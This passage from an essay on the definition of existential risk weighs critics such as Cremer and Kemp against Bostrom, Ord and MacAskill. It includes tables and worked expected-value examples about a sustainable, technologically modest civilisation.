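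The alternative that Loi and colleagues propose starts with rights and accountability. AlgorithmWatch develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, studies the information voters get from chatbots during elections, and investigates the effects of data centres on nearby communities. Loi and colleagues expect this work to build institutions that could also handle later dangers. That may be right for dangers that grow slowly, but it is less reassuring if a dangerous system could arrive before the institutions are strong enough.

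### What the definitions need

The critics' targets come apart when each contested belief is checked against the definition and the case for priority.

| Contested belief | Does the definition need it? | Does the case for priority need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Posthuman lives could be far better than ours | No, although Bostrom relies on what future technology could achieve to explain why stagnation would be bad | No, but it raises the stakes |
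| Additional happy people make the world better | Only if the person using an expected-value definition counts value that way | Usually for small risks of extinction, but not for large ones |
| Effects on the far future matter most | No | Only for the strong longtermist argument |
| One scale can measure everything of value | Yes for expected value, no for extinction | Yes, if the case compares projects by expected value |

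Extinction would also kill everyone alive, so a large enough risk of it matters even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. A 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to alarm such a person. An asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone this century means 8,000, far fewer than malaria kills every year. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at several per cent therefore hardly needs longtermism to justify working to reduce that risk.

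People can also agree that extinction would be terrible while disagreeing about why. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. She and a total utilitarian could still use the same extinction forecast.

An extinction-only definition still leaves some disputes. Cremer and Kemp would study the survival of *Homo sapiens*, a species whose living members researchers can consult about their wishes. But Torres's case of a welcome evolution into another species would then count as extinction, and including successor species would raise again the question of which ones matter. The definition would also leave out permanent dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp seem to recognise this omission, since they suggest that researchers begin by describing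 dystopias that most moral theories would reject. A descriptive list would let people with different values work together, although, as Greaves objects, somebody would still have to use their own values to choose what went on it.

Ord answers part of the objection in *The Precipice*. He writes that his focus on humanity does not mean that "only humans count", and that it leaves room for the value of animals, the environment and whoever succeeds us. He uses "humanity" as shorthand for beings that can work out what is good and act on it. He names humans because they are the only such beings we know of, and he would include any new moral agents that we create.

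This is a good answer to the charge that only one species matters under Ord's definition. Someone devoted to wilderness or animal welfare can use the definition, as long as they expect people to protect those things eventually. The answer will not satisfy someone who thinks that human power does more harm than good and always will. It also doesn't address Cremer and Kemp's point that people have to choose between some values before any Long Reflection begins.

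Recent longtermist proposals also differ in how much they assume. MacAskill's 2025 proposal, "viatopia", does not commit anyone to a particular utopia, though people would still have to agree on which societies qualify as viatopias. Loi and colleagues' objection to the expected-value definition would also apply to the "grand challenges" that MacAskill and Assadi proposed in 2026, because both rely on a single scale of value.

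### A modest civilisation

Cremer and Kemp's best example is a future in which humanity lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. In one version of this future, a billion people are alive at any one time, they have good lives of about a century each, and they have chosen not to settle space or build superintelligence.

In Bostrom's classification this is permanent stagnation, which is a type of existential catastrophe. Yet about 10¹⁶ people would live in it, as many as in the Earth-bound future Bostrom used in 2013 to show how much an existential catastrophe could destroy.

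He could reply that the alternative would contain even more people. Beard and Torres take an estimate from "Astronomical Waste" that the stars of our supercluster could support 10²³ biological people in a single century, ten million times as many as the modest civilisation in its whole history. A total utilitarian who accepts that estimate would conclude that choosing the modest civilisation gives up almost all the value the future could have.

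The expected-value definition cannot be applied until someone assigns values to the possible futures. Suppose that before a choice there is a 50% chance of early extinction, a 49% chance of a modest future and a 1% chance of settling space, and that the choice makes the modest future certain. Let extinction be worth 0 and the modest future 1.

| How the person values the future | Value of settling space | Expected value before | Expected value after | Existential catastrophe? |
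|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the total number of good lives | 10 million | About 100,000 | 1 | Yes, at any threshold in use |
| By how well people live, with settlers living no better | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No, the value doubles |

The two people use the same formula and agree about every probability, so they disagree only at the last step, where they put a value on the settled future. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that the formula cannot be used without contested values, but wrong if they mean that those values must be utilitarian or transhumanist.

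Whether the modest civilisation's end counts as "premature extinction" depends on how long humanity ought to last, which is another value judgment. The civilisation will die out when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, though its people could have survived longer if they had left. Bostrom would call that extinction premature because it comes before technological maturity, but someone else might say that a billion years is long enough for a species.

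Ord has a factual objection to the example. He warns that giving up technological progress would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". Cremer and Kemp put those risks at no more than about 0.05% per century. At that rate a civilisation would last around 200,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a billion, it would need to reduce the risk to about one in 14 million per century. Cremer and Kemp reply that people could develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every dangerous technology. If so, the modest civilisation still has to make progress in some fields, and the disagreement is about which ones.

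Whether a modest civilisation has lost its potential also depends on how it stays modest. If each generation is free to reconsider, the best possible future remains open and humanity has not literally lost its potential. But a civilisation with that freedom is unlikely to make the same choice for a billion years. Even with only a one-in-a-million chance of changing course each century, the probability of never doing so in ten million centuries is about one in 22,000. A civilisation that was certain to remain modest would probably need something to stop its people from changing their minds, such as a constitution that machines enforce. Cremer and Kemp would have their own reason to object to that, because they want the public to decide which risks to take.
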